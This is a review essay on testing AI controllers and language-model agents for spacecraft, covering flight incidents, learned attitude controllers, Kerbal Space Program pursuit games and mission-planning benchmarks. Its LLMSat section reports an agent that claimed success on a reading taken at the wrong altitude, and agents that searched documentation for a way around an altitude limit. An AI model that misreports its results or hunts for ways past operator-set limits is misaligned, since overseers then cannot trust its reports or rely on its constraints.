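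The inquiry board recommended simple checks, such as rejecting any negative altitude. It also believed the lander could still have touched down safely after the gyroscope error, for example by using the radar to work out which way was down. Tolker-Nielsen adds that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have found the other weaknesses.

### The Remote Agent Experiment

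Remote Agent, a program that planned and commanded a spacecraft's activities, is the closest of the three cases to a language-model agent. NASA let it control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, in May 1999 (Tung, Taylor and colleagues, 1999, *Spacecraft Autonomy Flight Experience*). It sent its commands to the probe's ordinary flight software, so its role was supervisory.

According to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space*, Remote Agent started at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May and ran the probe for nearly a day, during which it handled a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not sent the command to shut down the ion engine when it should have. The component that issues commands had stopped, although other parts of the program were still running. The engineers established that the probe was safe, left the program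 on while they collected data, and ended the experiment by command at 4:10 p.m.

The cause was a timing error when two parts of the program exchanged information, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. In a typical fault of this kind, one part checks for a message, finds none, and starts waiting just as the message arrives. It misses the message and waits forever. Such a fault appears only when two events happen within a very short interval, so many tests can miss it.

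Here the code failed, but the plan and the data were sound. People on the ground caught the fault when they noticed a missing command. They had time because an ion engine produces very little thrust and the ordinary flight software was still working underneath.

The team judged that the remaining tests were safe without an immediate repair, so it asked Remote Agent for a new plan and let the program fly the probe for six more hours. Nobody had planned the fault that stopped Remote Agent, but the program did well on the failures that the experimenters had prepared. SpaceDaily reports, for instance, that it detected a simulated stuck thruster and switched to a different set of thrusters.

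### A learned controller on InnoCube

Reinforcement-learning controllers have a much shorter flight record. Djebko and colleagues describe LeLaR, their controller for the small satellite InnoCube, as the first AI-based attitude controller to succeed in orbit. Its first test took place on 30 October 2025. An earlier European project tried something similar on another small satellite, OPS-SAT, but its full control loop never got beyond simulation and ground tests. The US Naval Research Laboratory flew a reinforcement-learning controller in May 2025 on an Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station, so the claim about LeLaR is best read as a first for satellites.

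The LeLaR network takes 39 numbers, including the attitude error and the wheel speeds at the last two time steps, and returns three wheel torques. It fits in a file of about 105 kilobytes. InnoCube's 40-megahertz processor computes the torques in 38 milliseconds, and the control loop runs once per second. The last stage of training alone covered a billion time steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

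The team based the simulated sensor noise on vacuum-chamber measurements and increased it by 20%. They varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%. They also varied by up to 25% the error in cancelling the satellite's magnetism, which pushes against the Earth's field. The reward included penalties for turning faster than 10 degrees per second and for abrupt changes in torque. The torque penalty was meant to stop the network from exploiting the speed penalty by switching the wheels violently back and forth.

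The real satellite still differed from the simulated one:

- After the wheels switched on, each took a random time of up to about 20 seconds to respond.
- At low speeds, the measured wheel speed sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute when the wheel had done nothing of the sort.
- Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes ignored commands for several seconds.
- The satellite used one set of magnetic coils to cancel its magnetism, although the team had planned on two.

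The team chose not to retrain the network for these differences. The missing coils happened to fall within the 25% variation, but the simulator had not included the wheel faults. During one turn on 8 December, an unresponsive wheel delayed the network, which reached its target once the wheel was working again.

Djebko and colleagues then tested LeLaR and InnoCube's PD controller on the same series of turns. A turn counted as settled if the error stayed below one degree on all three axes for at least 15 seconds. Each controller had 120 seconds per turn in the first series and about 150 in the second.

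| Series, December 2025 | LeLaR | PD controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | 7 settled, in 44 to 96 seconds | 3 settled, in 66 to 74 seconds |
| Six different turns | 6 settled, in 52 to 124 seconds | 2 settled, in 78 and 134 seconds |

Altogether, LeLaR settled in all 13 of its turns and the PD controller in 5 of its 13. If the two were equally good and the turns were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 comparisons. The difference is therefore probably real, but it doesn't show that learned controllers are better than classical ones. Engineers had tuned the PD controller by hand in simulation, for a mission whose strictest requirement was to point within 17 degrees, and had not adjusted it since launch. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a comparison with a well-tuned controller to later work.

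InnoCube has no star tracker, so during these tests it calculated its attitude from gyroscope readings alone. The error of less than one degree is relative to that calculated attitude and does not measure how accurately the satellite pointed in the sky. Hitomi's control loop was also following its computed attitude, which was wrong, while the telescope turned away from the Sun. A well-calibrated gyroscope drifts little over a few minutes, however, so the comparison between the two controllers is probably fair.

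The team protected the satellite with a set of limits called a Safety Cage. The wheels could use less than a tenth of their top speed, and the controller would have shut off if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. Unsupervised experiments could last at most 15 minutes. LeLaR never triggered a shutdown. If it had, InnoCube could have drifted safely with its wheels off, because it has solar panels on all four long sides and gets enough power even while tumbling. Most spacecraft, including Hitomi, could not tumble as safely.

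### The Air Force flight

On 28 July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced a similar test. According to AFRL (2026), the laboratory trained a neural network by reinforcement learning and uploaded it to a small satellite already in orbit. The network turned the satellite as its mission required while avoiding hazardous conditions, within a single orbit and without human intervention.

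The flight also carried two protective systems. A watchdog checks for situations outside the network's verified range, where a backup should take over. Guardrails monitor the satellite's state and the network's commands, and are meant to intervene near a safety limit. Both ran in shadow mode, so they recorded what they would have done but could not act.

Shadow mode is a sensible first step because it can reveal false alarms without disturbing the flight and, if a real problem occurs, show whether the watchdog would have missed it. But it cannot test the handover to the backup. On Hitomi, the decision to hand over was correct, but the backup then caused the satellite to break apart.

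AFRL does not report the pointing accuracy, the number of turns, or how often the protective systems would have intervened. Its announcement calls the basic capability proven in orbit, which is reasonable if it means that a neural network can do the job at least once, but the flight is very weak evidence of reliability. If it counts as one successful trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%.

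### Causes without rates

Flights that succeed by luck rarely get an inquiry, so inquiries can explain what caused a loss but not how often that cause leads to one. JAXA lists 19 star-tracker problems that Hitomi survived before the fatal one, but not how many times the tracker started normally. Even with that number, the risk from a tracker fault would be hard to estimate, because the last fault was fatal only in combination with a frozen estimate, a disabled check and a bad thruster table.

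The orbital demonstrations do report the number of trials, but the numbers are small. If LeLaR's 13 turns were independent, its failure rate could still be about one in five. Most of the turns were also easier than an emergency would be. The team did not fly the network with a broken wheel or a failed gyroscope, both of which an operational profile for a real mission would have to include. The results are good evidence that a controller trained in simulation can work on a healthy satellite whose hardware differs somewhat from the simulator.

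The case for using a language model depends on the job. In direct control, the alternatives are a PD rule and a 105-kilobyte network, both of which can produce a command every second on a tiny processor. The case is stronger in supervision, the job done by Remote Agent and the people on the ground. An agent reading Hitomi's telemetry might have noticed the falling power on the first of the three passes, more than four hours before the satellite broke up.

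A much simpler program could also have noticed the problem. After the accident, JAXA recommended that a satellite without usable star readings should judge its attitude from direct measurements, such as the sun sensor or the power from the solar panels. A fair trial would compare the language model with a conventional system that includes this change, since almost any extra check would look good compared with Hitomi's original system. The trial should also count the mistakes the agent introduces, because an agent preparing the thruster table could have made the same sign error as the operator. JAXA's rule is to run any setting that engineers did not verify before launch through a simulator before sending it, which would catch the error whether the operator or the agent made it.

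## Language models steering simulated spacecraft

The most detailed test of a language model in direct control is a chase between two spacecraft in Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly accurate orbital mechanics. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, used the game to run a contest for automatic pilots. Carrasco and colleagues entered an agent built on GPT-3.5, with no conventional controller between the model's answers and the thrusters. It came second, behind an entry based on differential equations. They later repeated the work with the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, which they could run and retrain on their own workstation.

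### The pursuit game

The agent flies the pursuer, and a script flies an identical craft, the evader. The chase has four versions, E1 to E4. In E3, which supplies most of the results, the evader flees at full thrust once the pursuer comes within a set distance. The main measure is the pursuer's closest distance to the evader.

At each step, the game outputs the time, the pursuer's mass and propellant, and the positions and velocities of both craft, and a program writes these into a prompt. The game measures positions from the planet's centre, so the coordinates run to about 750,000 metres even when the craft are a kilometre apart. The program also adds quantities such as the relative velocity so that GPT-3.5 does not have to calculate them. In an example from *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators*, the evader is 1,045 metres away and the pursuer is closing at about 28 metres per second.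 If neither craft fires its engine again, they will pass 234 metres apart in 37 seconds.

The model replies with a function call, a structured piece of text that names a command and its settings. In the early version, the settings were three numbers between −1 and 1, one for the thrust along each axis. Later versions used words such as "forward", "left" and "up", each meaning full thrust. The program passes the command to the game, and the cycle repeats.

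The table gives the average closest distance in E3. The averages leave out failed runs, so they flatter the agents that failed often.

| Pilot | Average closest distance (m) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | 6 | not given |
| GPT-3.5 with step-by-step prompt | 22 | 0% |
| LLaMA-3 trained on 25 or 50 bot flights | 29 to 30 | 0% |
| The bot that supplied those flights | 36 | not given |
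| Lambert-MPC | 48 | not given |
| iLQGames | 61 | not given |
| LLaMA-3 without extra training | 141 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 trained on two human games | 160 | 0.2% |
| Naive baseline | 225 | not given |
| GPT-3.5 without extra training | 200 or 328, in two sets of tests | 30% to 37.5% |
| PPO | 2,346 | not given |

Lambert-MPC is a form of model predictive control that repeatedly recalculates an orbit to meet the target. iLQGames also predicts the opponent's best moves. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method.

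### Failed calls and a wrong hint

A bad function call ended the game or froze the agent, and the team counted either as a failure. Bad calls tended to occur in succession, often starting with the model's first reply, so the team wrote that reply by hand, with a correct call, and put it in the conversation history. The failure rate fell from 30% to 17%, but the model then copied the opening command and kept thrusting straight at the evader. The team added a second handwritten reply, which the program inserted when the predicted closest approach was less than 60 seconds away, so ordinary code chose when to change tactics. With both replies, the average distance fell from 328 to 132 metres.

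GPT-3.5 performed far better when it was prompted to reason step by step before acting and given a worked example, in which a pursuer drifting right and down relative to its target should thrust left, up and forward. With this prompt, it had no failures, and its average closest distance was between 15 and 22 metres in all four versions of the chase.

However, the worked example contains most of the solution. A few lines of code could choose the same command from the signs of the velocity components. Carrasco and colleagues say one could argue that such a prompt "hacks" the model. They also used the newest release of GPT-3.5 for this test and replaced numbers with words in the commands, so step-by-step reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop in failures.

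The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on 647 pairs of readings and commands from two recorded games played by a person. Bad calls almost disappeared, but the agent still came no closer than 160 metres on average.

One cause was a hint in the prompt that told the model to accelerate towards the evader. This works at the start of the chase but fails near the end, because a spacecraft keeps its speed until it thrusts the other way. If a pursuer is closing at 28 metres per second and can decelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, it has to start braking 784 metres away. The GPT-3.5 agents followed the hint with commands that would all have passed a format check, but they overshot the evader at more than 70 metres per second, compared with less than 4 for the human player.

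### Weaknesses in the comparison

The fine-tuned LLaMA appears to beat both classical control and reinforcement learning. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak evidence, because the game runs only in real time and cannot run many simulations in parallel, which limits training. At that speed, the last training stage of LeLaR, InnoCube's learned controller, would have taken about 32 years. The contest's designers intended the game for testing agents, not training them. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is unsuitable in this scenario, but the result may be due more to the simulator than to the method.

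The classical results, for Lambert-MPC, iLQGames and PPO, come from a 2023 paper by the contest's organisers. Carrasco and colleagues did not rerun those agents, so these results do not come from a side-by-side test either.

The fairest comparison for the LLaMA model is with the bot that supplied its training flights, a simple classical controller. The bot lines up its motion with the evader and calculates its braking distance. If it has room to stop, it thrusts forward. Otherwise, it brakes when it is closing too fast. The LLaMA model trained on 50 of the bot's flights chose the same command as the bot 96% of the time, and came about 7 metres closer to the evader than the bot did on average.

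Carrasco and colleagues attribute this gain to the model's prior knowledge and reasoning, but delay could also explain it. The fine-tuned models took more than three seconds to reply. Even the slowest spacecraft they steered past the evader was still moving at 18 metres per second, so it travelled about 60 metres between commands. Braking late could easily account for 7 metres.

The bot wins clearly on the contest's full score, in which lower is better:

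score = (0.1 × distance)² + (0.5 × speed)^1.5 + (0.1 × fuel)^1.25 + 0.01 × time

Distance and speed are those at the closest approach. The bot's best score was 64, and LLaMA's best was 184. The LLaMA flight that used the least fuel still used about three and a half times as much as the bot's, partly because late commands needed further corrections. Carrasco and colleagues note that they trained LLaMA after the contest and aimed for distance rather than score. That is a reasonable goal for an experiment, but an operator would have little reason to replace the bot with a slower imitation that burns more fuel.

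The published reply times for GPT-3.5 are also doubtful. The averages run from about 0.6 to 1 second, but the column of best times is identical to the column of best scores. One agent has a best time of 759.69 milliseconds and a best score of 759.69. Applying the scoring formula to the agents' distances, speeds and fuel gives all five figures to within 3%, so they are almost certainly scores. The LLaMA times do not have this problem. They average 8.6 seconds before fine-tuning and 3.3 to 3.5 seconds after it, which is fast enough only for a slow control loop.

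Neither paper states the number of runs, but the failure rates suggest there were few. Three failures in 8 runs give 37.5%, and 7 in 19 give 36.8%. If the 37.5% does come from 8 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 76%. A rate of 0% is no more precise, because an agent that fails 14% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 runs without failing. The rates of 0.1% and 0.2% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 cannot come from so few runs, so they may be rates per call instead.

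*Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026) uses a sounder design for similar games between classical controllers and planners. Every controller starts from the same set of positions. The experiments also vary the craft's manoeuvring ability, propellant and sensor noise, to separate encounters in which the equipment determines the outcome from those in which the choice of controller matters. Researchers could run the same test on a language model, with its reply time included.

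### Orbit transfers and landings

Zucchelli and colleagues asked for numerical thrust commands on most of their four problems and compared their fine-tuned models with optimizers, programs that search for the best trajectory. The easiest problem was the unstable spring described earlier. Its simulation needed 20 commands a second, far more than a model with the reply times in Carrasco and colleagues' study could supply, so the result measures the quality of the commands without the effect of delay.

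Delay matters less in their orbit-transfer problem. The model had to enlarge an orbit, make it circular and remove a tilt of 26.6 degrees within one revolution, using as little thrust as possible. The problem has no fixed size, but if its unit of distance is the Earth's radius, the orbit's semi-major axis (half its longest diameter) grows from about 8,100 to 12,800 kilometres, and the model has 16 seconds for each command.

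Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters learned the transfer from 1,600 example trajectories and reached the target from all 100 test positions. The optimizer succeeded from 83, found no solution from 4, and needed extra revolutions from the other 13. When Zucchelli and colleagues shifted the starting positions away from the training examples by half a standard deviation, the model missed the target once and the optimizer again failed 17 times. The model was less precise than the optimizer, which met a much tighter tolerance whenever it succeeded. In the shifted test, the model's typical position error was 0.0039 units, or about 25 kilometres on the scale of the Earth.

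This robustness is an advantage for the language model, but the optimizer was at a disadvantage because it started every search from the same crude guess, with all the unknowns set to zero. An engineer would normally try others. The optimizer's failures are also easy to catch before the engine fires, since software can detect that a search has not converged and count the revolutions in a plan. The language model computes one thrust at a time, so an operator would learn about a miss only by simulating the whole transfer or flying it.

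Zucchelli and colleagues also trained a conventional neural network on the same 1,600 trajectories as their two Llama-2 models, then tested them from starting positions up to 2.5 standard deviations away from the training examples. Both Llama-2 models stayed more accurate than the network, even though the team had removed some of the network's worst runs from the results. The 13-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller one. The comparison suggests that training on text helps with numerical patterns that have nothing to do with language.

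Another problem required the model to reach a balance point between the Earth and the Moon by choosing one of two thrust values on each axis. After 10 example trajectories, three Llama models missed by 77 to 178 kilometres on average. After 1,000 examples, the average miss was 5 to 7 kilometres and the worst was 22 to 29 kilometres. Carrasco and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically needs thousands of games. This comparison somewhat favours the language models, because a classical method must first solve each example trajectory.

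Landing went much worse. Touchdown errors in the scatter plot reach about 70 metres in position and 45 metres per second in velocity, and a lander that hits the ground at tens of metres per second is lost. The models also broke the thrust limits near the end of the descent. The landing that uses the least fuel switches abruptly between minimum and maximum thrust, so small errors have large effects, and the training data contained few examples of recovery close to the ground. The optimizer was robust here because the landing problem has a mathematical form that guarantees a solution can be found.

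### Steering from screenshots

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. In *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain*, Carrasco, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025) gave such models screenshots of the Kerbal Space Program dashboard and a few readings as text. They hoped that the game's round navigation display would be easier to interpret than columns of coordinates.

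They used a different game from the one in the contest. The agent flies a "bandit" that must approach one spacecraft, the "lady", and avoid another, the "guard". The score is the square of the closest distance to the lady plus a penalty that grows as the guard gets nearer, so a lower score is again better.

| Agent | Average distance to the lady (m) | Average distance to the guard (m) | Average score |
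|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 with images | 18 | 291 | 3,961 |
| GPT-4o with images | 30 | 234 | 5,626 |
| Claude 3.5 with text | 79 | 90 | 18,938 |
| Claude 3.5 with images | 52 | 175 | 21,488 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned for pursuit, text | 13 | 12 | 105,045 |
| GPT-4o with text | 488 | 361 | 260,901 |

The fine-tuned LLaMA came closest to the lady, the target craft, but also passed within about 12 metres of the guard. It had learned to chase one craft and did so in a game where that was a mistake. A test that recorded only the distance to the lady would have ranked it first.

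The images may not explain why the vision agents did better, since the text agents used prompts written for the simpler pursuit game. These results do not support the claim that the language models outperform most traditional methods, because the figures for PPO, iLQGames and Lambert-MPC come from the pursuit game, which had no guard to avoid.

Replies took about 3 to 11 seconds. The team judged OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, too slow for the game. It also found that the vision models could read the dashboard but could not judge motion, such as whether an object was getting closer.

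The same study began testing a robot arm for inspecting satellites. The control program handles one camera image at a time and ignores new images until the arm has finished moving, so a slow reply delays the arm but does not leave an old command running. The team fine-tuned a robot-control model on 10 recorded sessions, fewer than the recommended 50. The model chose the same action as the human operator in 69.5% of the examples held back for testing. This figure covers only single movements, and the study gives no success rate for complete inspections.

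### LLMSat

In *LLMSat*, Maranto (2024) gave GPT-4 primary control of a simulated spacecraft orbiting Saturn's moon Enceladus, an arrangement he calls the pilot role. The model planned the mission and typed the commands, while an autopilot controlled the thrust during engine burns. After each command, the model read the result and wrote its reasoning before choosing the next step. Maranto ran each of three missions five times.

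| Mission | Successful runs | Average length of a run (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Take a temperature reading below 100 km | 4 of 5 | 54,000 |
| Recognise that a landing mission is impossible | 3 of 5 | 104,000 |
| Take two readings in different orbits | 2 of 5 | 127,000 |

The agent failed the simplest mission once. It correctly lowered the lowest point of its orbit to 95 kilometres, but then took the temperature reading immediately, on the far side of the orbit at an altitude of about 147 kilometres. The spacecraft's reply included the altitude, but the agent reported the temperature as if the mission had succeeded. An ordinary program could have rejected the reading by comparing its altitude with the one required.

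Failures on the two-reading mission were more varied. One agent's spacecraft escaped Enceladus's gravity, another agent took its second reading from too high an altitude, and a third confused the requirements for the two readings.

In the impossible mission, the agent had to bring a surface sample back to Earth using software that had no landing command. The correct response was to tell mission control that the mission was impossible, without wasting fuel. One agent instead lowered its orbit to 51 kilometres, just above the software's 50-kilometre limit, and only then determined that the limit ruled out a landing. No agent got below the limit in any run, although some searched the documentation for a way around it.

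When GPT-4 sent a badly formatted command, the spacecraft's software rejected it with an error message, and the agent usually corrected it on the next attempt. The same kind of mistake had ended games for GPT-3.5, so part of the improvement comes from an interface that lets the agent retry.

Maranto concluded that performance fell as missions became more complex, measuring complexity by run length. The trend is plausible, but five runs per mission are too few to establish it. If the easiest and hardest missions were equally difficult, a gap as large as 4 successes to 2 would still appear about half the time.

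In all three missions, the shortest run failed and the longest succeeded, so length alone does not explain the failures. This is evidence against one explanation Maranto offers, that the model loses coherence as the text grows. The agents that failed quickly had often skipped a check, while some successful agents used many thousands of tokens correcting their mistakes.

### Newer models and other roles

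GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the early LLaMA models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do. There appears to be no published repeat of the pursuit game with a 2026 model. The nearest substitute is Vals AI's *Time Horizon Index* (2026), in which an agent must build and run an entire space programme in Kerbal Space Program. On 7 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% and GPT-6 Astra 90.5%, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12%. These scores measure success on a long engineering task, so they do not show whether the leading models could steer against a moving opponent, where a good answer can be useless if it arrives late.

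In *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control*, Jain and Linares (2026) trained a reasoning model for direct control, first on examples and then with a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. They tested it on four control problems, the hardest of which was turning a spacecraft in three dimensions with limited thrust. They report that the model stabilised both linear and nonlinear systems and explained its commands in words. These trials do not prove that the model will always stabilise such systems, and its explanations may not give the real reasons for its commands.

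In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a language model develops a controller by proposing and running experiments on the ground, but "never flies or commands the vehicle". The 2024 paper on the pursuit game had suggested a similar approach, in which a language model writes a piloting program and improves it after each simulation. The finished program would not need the language model during flight, so it could respond quickly, and engineers could test a fixed version before launch.

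## Language-model agents as planners and operators in simulation

An agent that plans a mission from the ground usually has minutes or hours to reply, so delays matter much less than they did for the pursuit agents. It can also write, run and correct a program that searches for a good plan. Judging a plan is harder than measuring the distance between two spacecraft, because a schedule can look sensible and still include a photograph of a place the satellite cannot see at that moment. The most informative tests therefore use a verifier, an independent program that checks the agent's plan against physical and operational limits.

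### Seven kinds of mission plan

*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 35 held-out planning problems, five from each of seven families. Every agent received the data for the case, written rules, scientific software libraries, and a copy of the verifier that it could run but not read. Each agent had two hours on an eight-core desktop processor to produce one file, and nobody helped it or repaired the file afterwards.

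The verifier first checks that the plan file has the right format and that every action falls within an allowed time window. It then recalculates the geometry, such as whether a satellite can see its target and has had time to turn towards it, and adds up the use of batteries, antennas and other shared resources. A plan that fails any of these checks scores zero.

A valid plan receives a score from 0 to 100 for its value to the mission. For the scheduling of Earth observations, the formula is

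score = 45 × (share of tasks completed, weighted by importance) + 20 × (share of tasks completed) + 20 × (1 − average turnaround ÷ length of mission) + 15 × (1 − energy used ÷ total battery capacity)

In one case, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 completed 1,415 of 1,947 tasks, or 69% by weight. Its average turnaround was 18 minutes in a 12-hour mission, and it used energy equal to 60% of the battery capacity, for a score of 71. It scored 73 or 74 in three other cases. In the fifth, the verifier found no usable actions in the file, so the agent scored zero, which lowered its average to 58.

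Each agent combines a language model with a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools.

| Harness and model | Valid plans, of 35 | Valid plans that scored zero | Runs that wrote an answer before reading the main instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 4 | 6 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 1 | 17 |
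| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 6 | 15 |

By the 3/n rule, 35 valid plans out of 35 still allow a failure rate of about 9%.

The count of valid plans also overstates how many were useful. Of the 175 runs, 22 ended with an invalid plan or none, and another 16 ended with a valid plan that scored zero. Five more, the Opus 4.6 agent's plans for regional coverage, contained no usable actions but averaged 21 points, 15 for taking no images and about 6 for the charge left in the batteries. Altogether, 43 runs, about a quarter, produced nothing an operator could use. Newer models might do better, since the successors to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% in the Vals AI test, but there appears to be no published run of them on these problems.

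### Agents against specialised solvers

Wang and colleagues compared the agents with conventional optimization methods designed for each family. When they had two reference solutions for a case, they used the better one.

| Family | What the plan must do | Best agent | Best solver reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth observation | Share up to 1,970 imaging tasks among 20 to 28 satellites | 72.9 (GPT-5.4) | 76.0 |
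| SatNet | Share ground antennas among 257 to 333 requests in a week | 69.5 (GPT-5.4) | 61.6 |
| SPOT-5 | Choose which of up to 1,057 photographs to take | 61.9 (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6) | 60.9 |
| Revisit constellation | Design a group of satellites that sees each target often | 76.5 (Opus 4.6) | 71.0 |
| Relay constellation | Add relay satellites and schedule their links | 64.9 (GPT-5.4) | 61.8 |
| Regional coverage | Cover whole regions with strips of images | 73.2 (Kimi K2.6) | 86.4 |
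| Stereo imaging | Photograph each target from suitable pairs of angles | 68.9 (GPT-5.4) | 96.1 |

The best agents beat the references in four families, trailed slightly in Earth observation, and trailed badly in regional coverage and stereo imaging. The evidence for some of the four leads is weak. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's average on the relay problems runs from 56 to 78, which includes the solver's score, and the interval on SPOT-5 is even wider. The table also compares each reference with the best of five agents, chosen after the results were known, which favours the agents. The lead in revisit constellations is more convincing because the whole interval for Opus 4.6 (74 to 79) lies above the reference.

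The reference plans are not the best possible ones. Wang and colleagues took the SatNet figures from earlier papers and the SPOT-5 figures from archived solutions. Both problem sets are published, so the language models may have seen discussions of them in training.

In the successful runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent wrote a new optimization program for each case, whereas the existing solvers apply a fixed search strategy. The comparison was therefore often between two conventional programs, one of which the agent had written minutes earlier. In one relay problem, the GPT-5.4 agent found the times that still had no working connection, then tested new satellites only against those times until every request had service.

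In the good runs, the agent also used the verifier to correct its own physics. While designing a revisit constellation, the Opus 4.6 agent wrote a slightly wrong orbit calculation, and the verifier rejected a camera angle of 30.041 degrees because the limit was 30. The agent replaced its calculation with a more exact one from the supplied software and then produced a valid plan.

### Misread tasks and poor plans

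Wang and colleagues distinguish failures in which the agent misinterpreted the task from those in which it interpreted the task correctly but made a poor plan. The two kinds of failure need different remedies.

Opus 4.6's empty regional plans were clearly due to misreading. The short prompt included an instruction to use the files in a folder called "case". In the run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent listed that folder, missed the full instructions outside it, and inferred the plan's format from the data. It named the field for the satellite's tilt "roll_angle_deg" instead of the required "roll_deg". It then wrote its own checking program, and its plan of 64 actions passed, but the official verifier found no actions in the plan. The agent did not run its copy of the verifier in any of the five regional cases, although running it once would have shown zero coverage.

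MiniMax M2.7 had the other kind of failure on the relay problems. Four of its five plans were valid, but none carried any traffic. A relay network works only when the satellites' positions, links and timing all fit together, and the agent often stopped once its plan was valid. It ran the verifier about 19 times per case, so access to a verifier was not enough. In other runs, it kept relying on its own simulator after the verifier had contradicted the simulator's results.

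The Kimi agent also lost some of its score on one revisit problem because it left a weaker plan in the file that the researchers collected, even though it had found verified plans that needed fewer satellites. Spacecraft operators guard against this kind of mistake with version control and a final check before sending.

The Kimi agent's average of 0.25 on stereo imaging is harder to classify. The instructions gave a formula for the camera's sideways tilt but did not define which side was positive. The agent assumed the wrong side, so its images fell on the opposite side of the satellite's track and the pairs did not overlap. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign in two of its plans, target coverage rose from under 2% to 89% in one and from under 1% to 97% in the other. They accept that their wording partly caused the failure.

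Blaming the ambiguous instructions would not help an operator, because real spacecraft documents have such gaps too. A similar sign error contributed to the loss of Hitomi. The verifier's output showed that the Kimi agent's plan was valid but covered nothing, which was enough for the agent to suspect a mistake. GPT-5.4 averaged 69 with the same instructions, either because it resolved the ambiguity or because it guessed correctly.

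### Written advice and smaller models

To improve the agents that used OpenCode, Wang and colleagues gave them procedures written by people, or notes that agents had made while solving training cases. The full set of procedures raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on regional coverage from 36 to 55. With notes from its own earlier runs, the model satisfied 83% of relay demand instead of 56%.

The average includes some large losses. Notes raised service from zero to 100% in one relay case, but cut it from 92% to 19% in another because the agent reused a satellite arrangement that did not suit the new demand. Human operators also misapply old solutions. Because added notes can make an agent worse at a particular task, a team that lets it accumulate them during a mission would have to keep testing it.

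In a small supplementary test, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, which they hosted themselves, three times on each of the five SPOT-5 cases. With its parameters compressed to four bits each, a model of this size needs about 13.5 gigabytes, so it could fit in the memory of a well-equipped small satellite. Only 8 of the 15 attempts produced a valid plan, although one failure happened before the model had started. On one problem, the model scored 64 on the first attempt and zero on the next two. The five main agents ran each case only once, so their results do not show how much their scores would vary between runs.

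### Finding faults in telemetry

The planning problems came with correct data, but an operator also has to notice when the spacecraft's readings are wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ATSADBench, a benchmark for this task. The benchmark's data came from simulating a satellite for 2,000 seconds at a time, with a fault in a star tracker or gyroscope in the last 500 seconds. The fault made the sensor's reading freeze, shift by a fixed amount or gradually drift.

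Two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, searched for the faults using two methods. In the first, the model labelled suspicious readings directly. In the second, it predicted the next readings, and a program raised an alarm when the prediction was too far from the measurement.

The prediction method classified about 70% of time windows correctly when given a single channel of data. With several channels, accuracy fell to between 41% and 57% across both methods, which is close to chance. Liu and colleagues found that the models mistook normal fluctuations in healthy channels for faults.

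GCAD, a specialised neural network, did far better than the language models on these multi-channel tasks. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty readings the detector catches. GCAD averaged 0.94 for faults in backup sensors and 0.91 for faults in sensors that steer the satellite, while the best language-model averages were 0.56 and 0.57. Half of the test data were faulty, so a detector that flagged every reading would have scored 0.67.

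However, GCAD did poorly on single channels, averaging 0.32 and catching none of the frozen readings, while both language models averaged 0.71 with the prediction method. An operator could therefore gain from using GCAD and a language model together, though a few lines of ordinary code can easily catch a frozen sensor.

Three features of the test favour the specialised detectors. GCAD, unlike the language models, had trained on normal telemetry from the simulated satellite. Liu and colleagues reported the specialised detectors' best F1 scores. The language models were given only 5 or 10 seconds of multi-channel data at a time, compared with several minutes of single-channel data, although Liu and colleagues chose these lengths because they worked best in early trials. They also excluded commercial models, because aerospace organisations often cannot send confidential telemetry to an outside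 service. The results are good evidence against pasting raw telemetry into a 2025 model, but they do not cover an agent that can run GCAD as a tool.

Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3 on data from a real satellite. On 12 July 2022, a gyroscope fault spread through the satellite's attitude control system and eventually damaged its structure. The model raised two false alarms, lasting 37 and 19 seconds, before the fault, then raised an alarm promptly when the fault began. Adding one hand-picked example of normal telemetry to the prompt removed the false alarms. When a program instead chose the example by finding the most similar stretch of normal telemetry, the model raised a false alarm lasting more than four minutes. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single event, and the researchers had selected the model and method after seeing the benchmark results.

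*PHOENIX* (Islam and Moraliyage, 2026) cites ATSADBench as a reason to train a small language model on satellite faults and put it aboard a CubeSat, a satellite roughly the size of a shoebox. A model that could repair faults by itself would be valuable during the long gaps in contact, but the fine-tuned model has not yet been tested. The algorithm carries out each new repair and stores it for reuse without checking whether it worked, so a bad repair could be repeated. ATSADBench does not support the paper's claim that reliable detection requires fine-tuning a language model, since GCAD is not a language model.

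### A copilot for the power system

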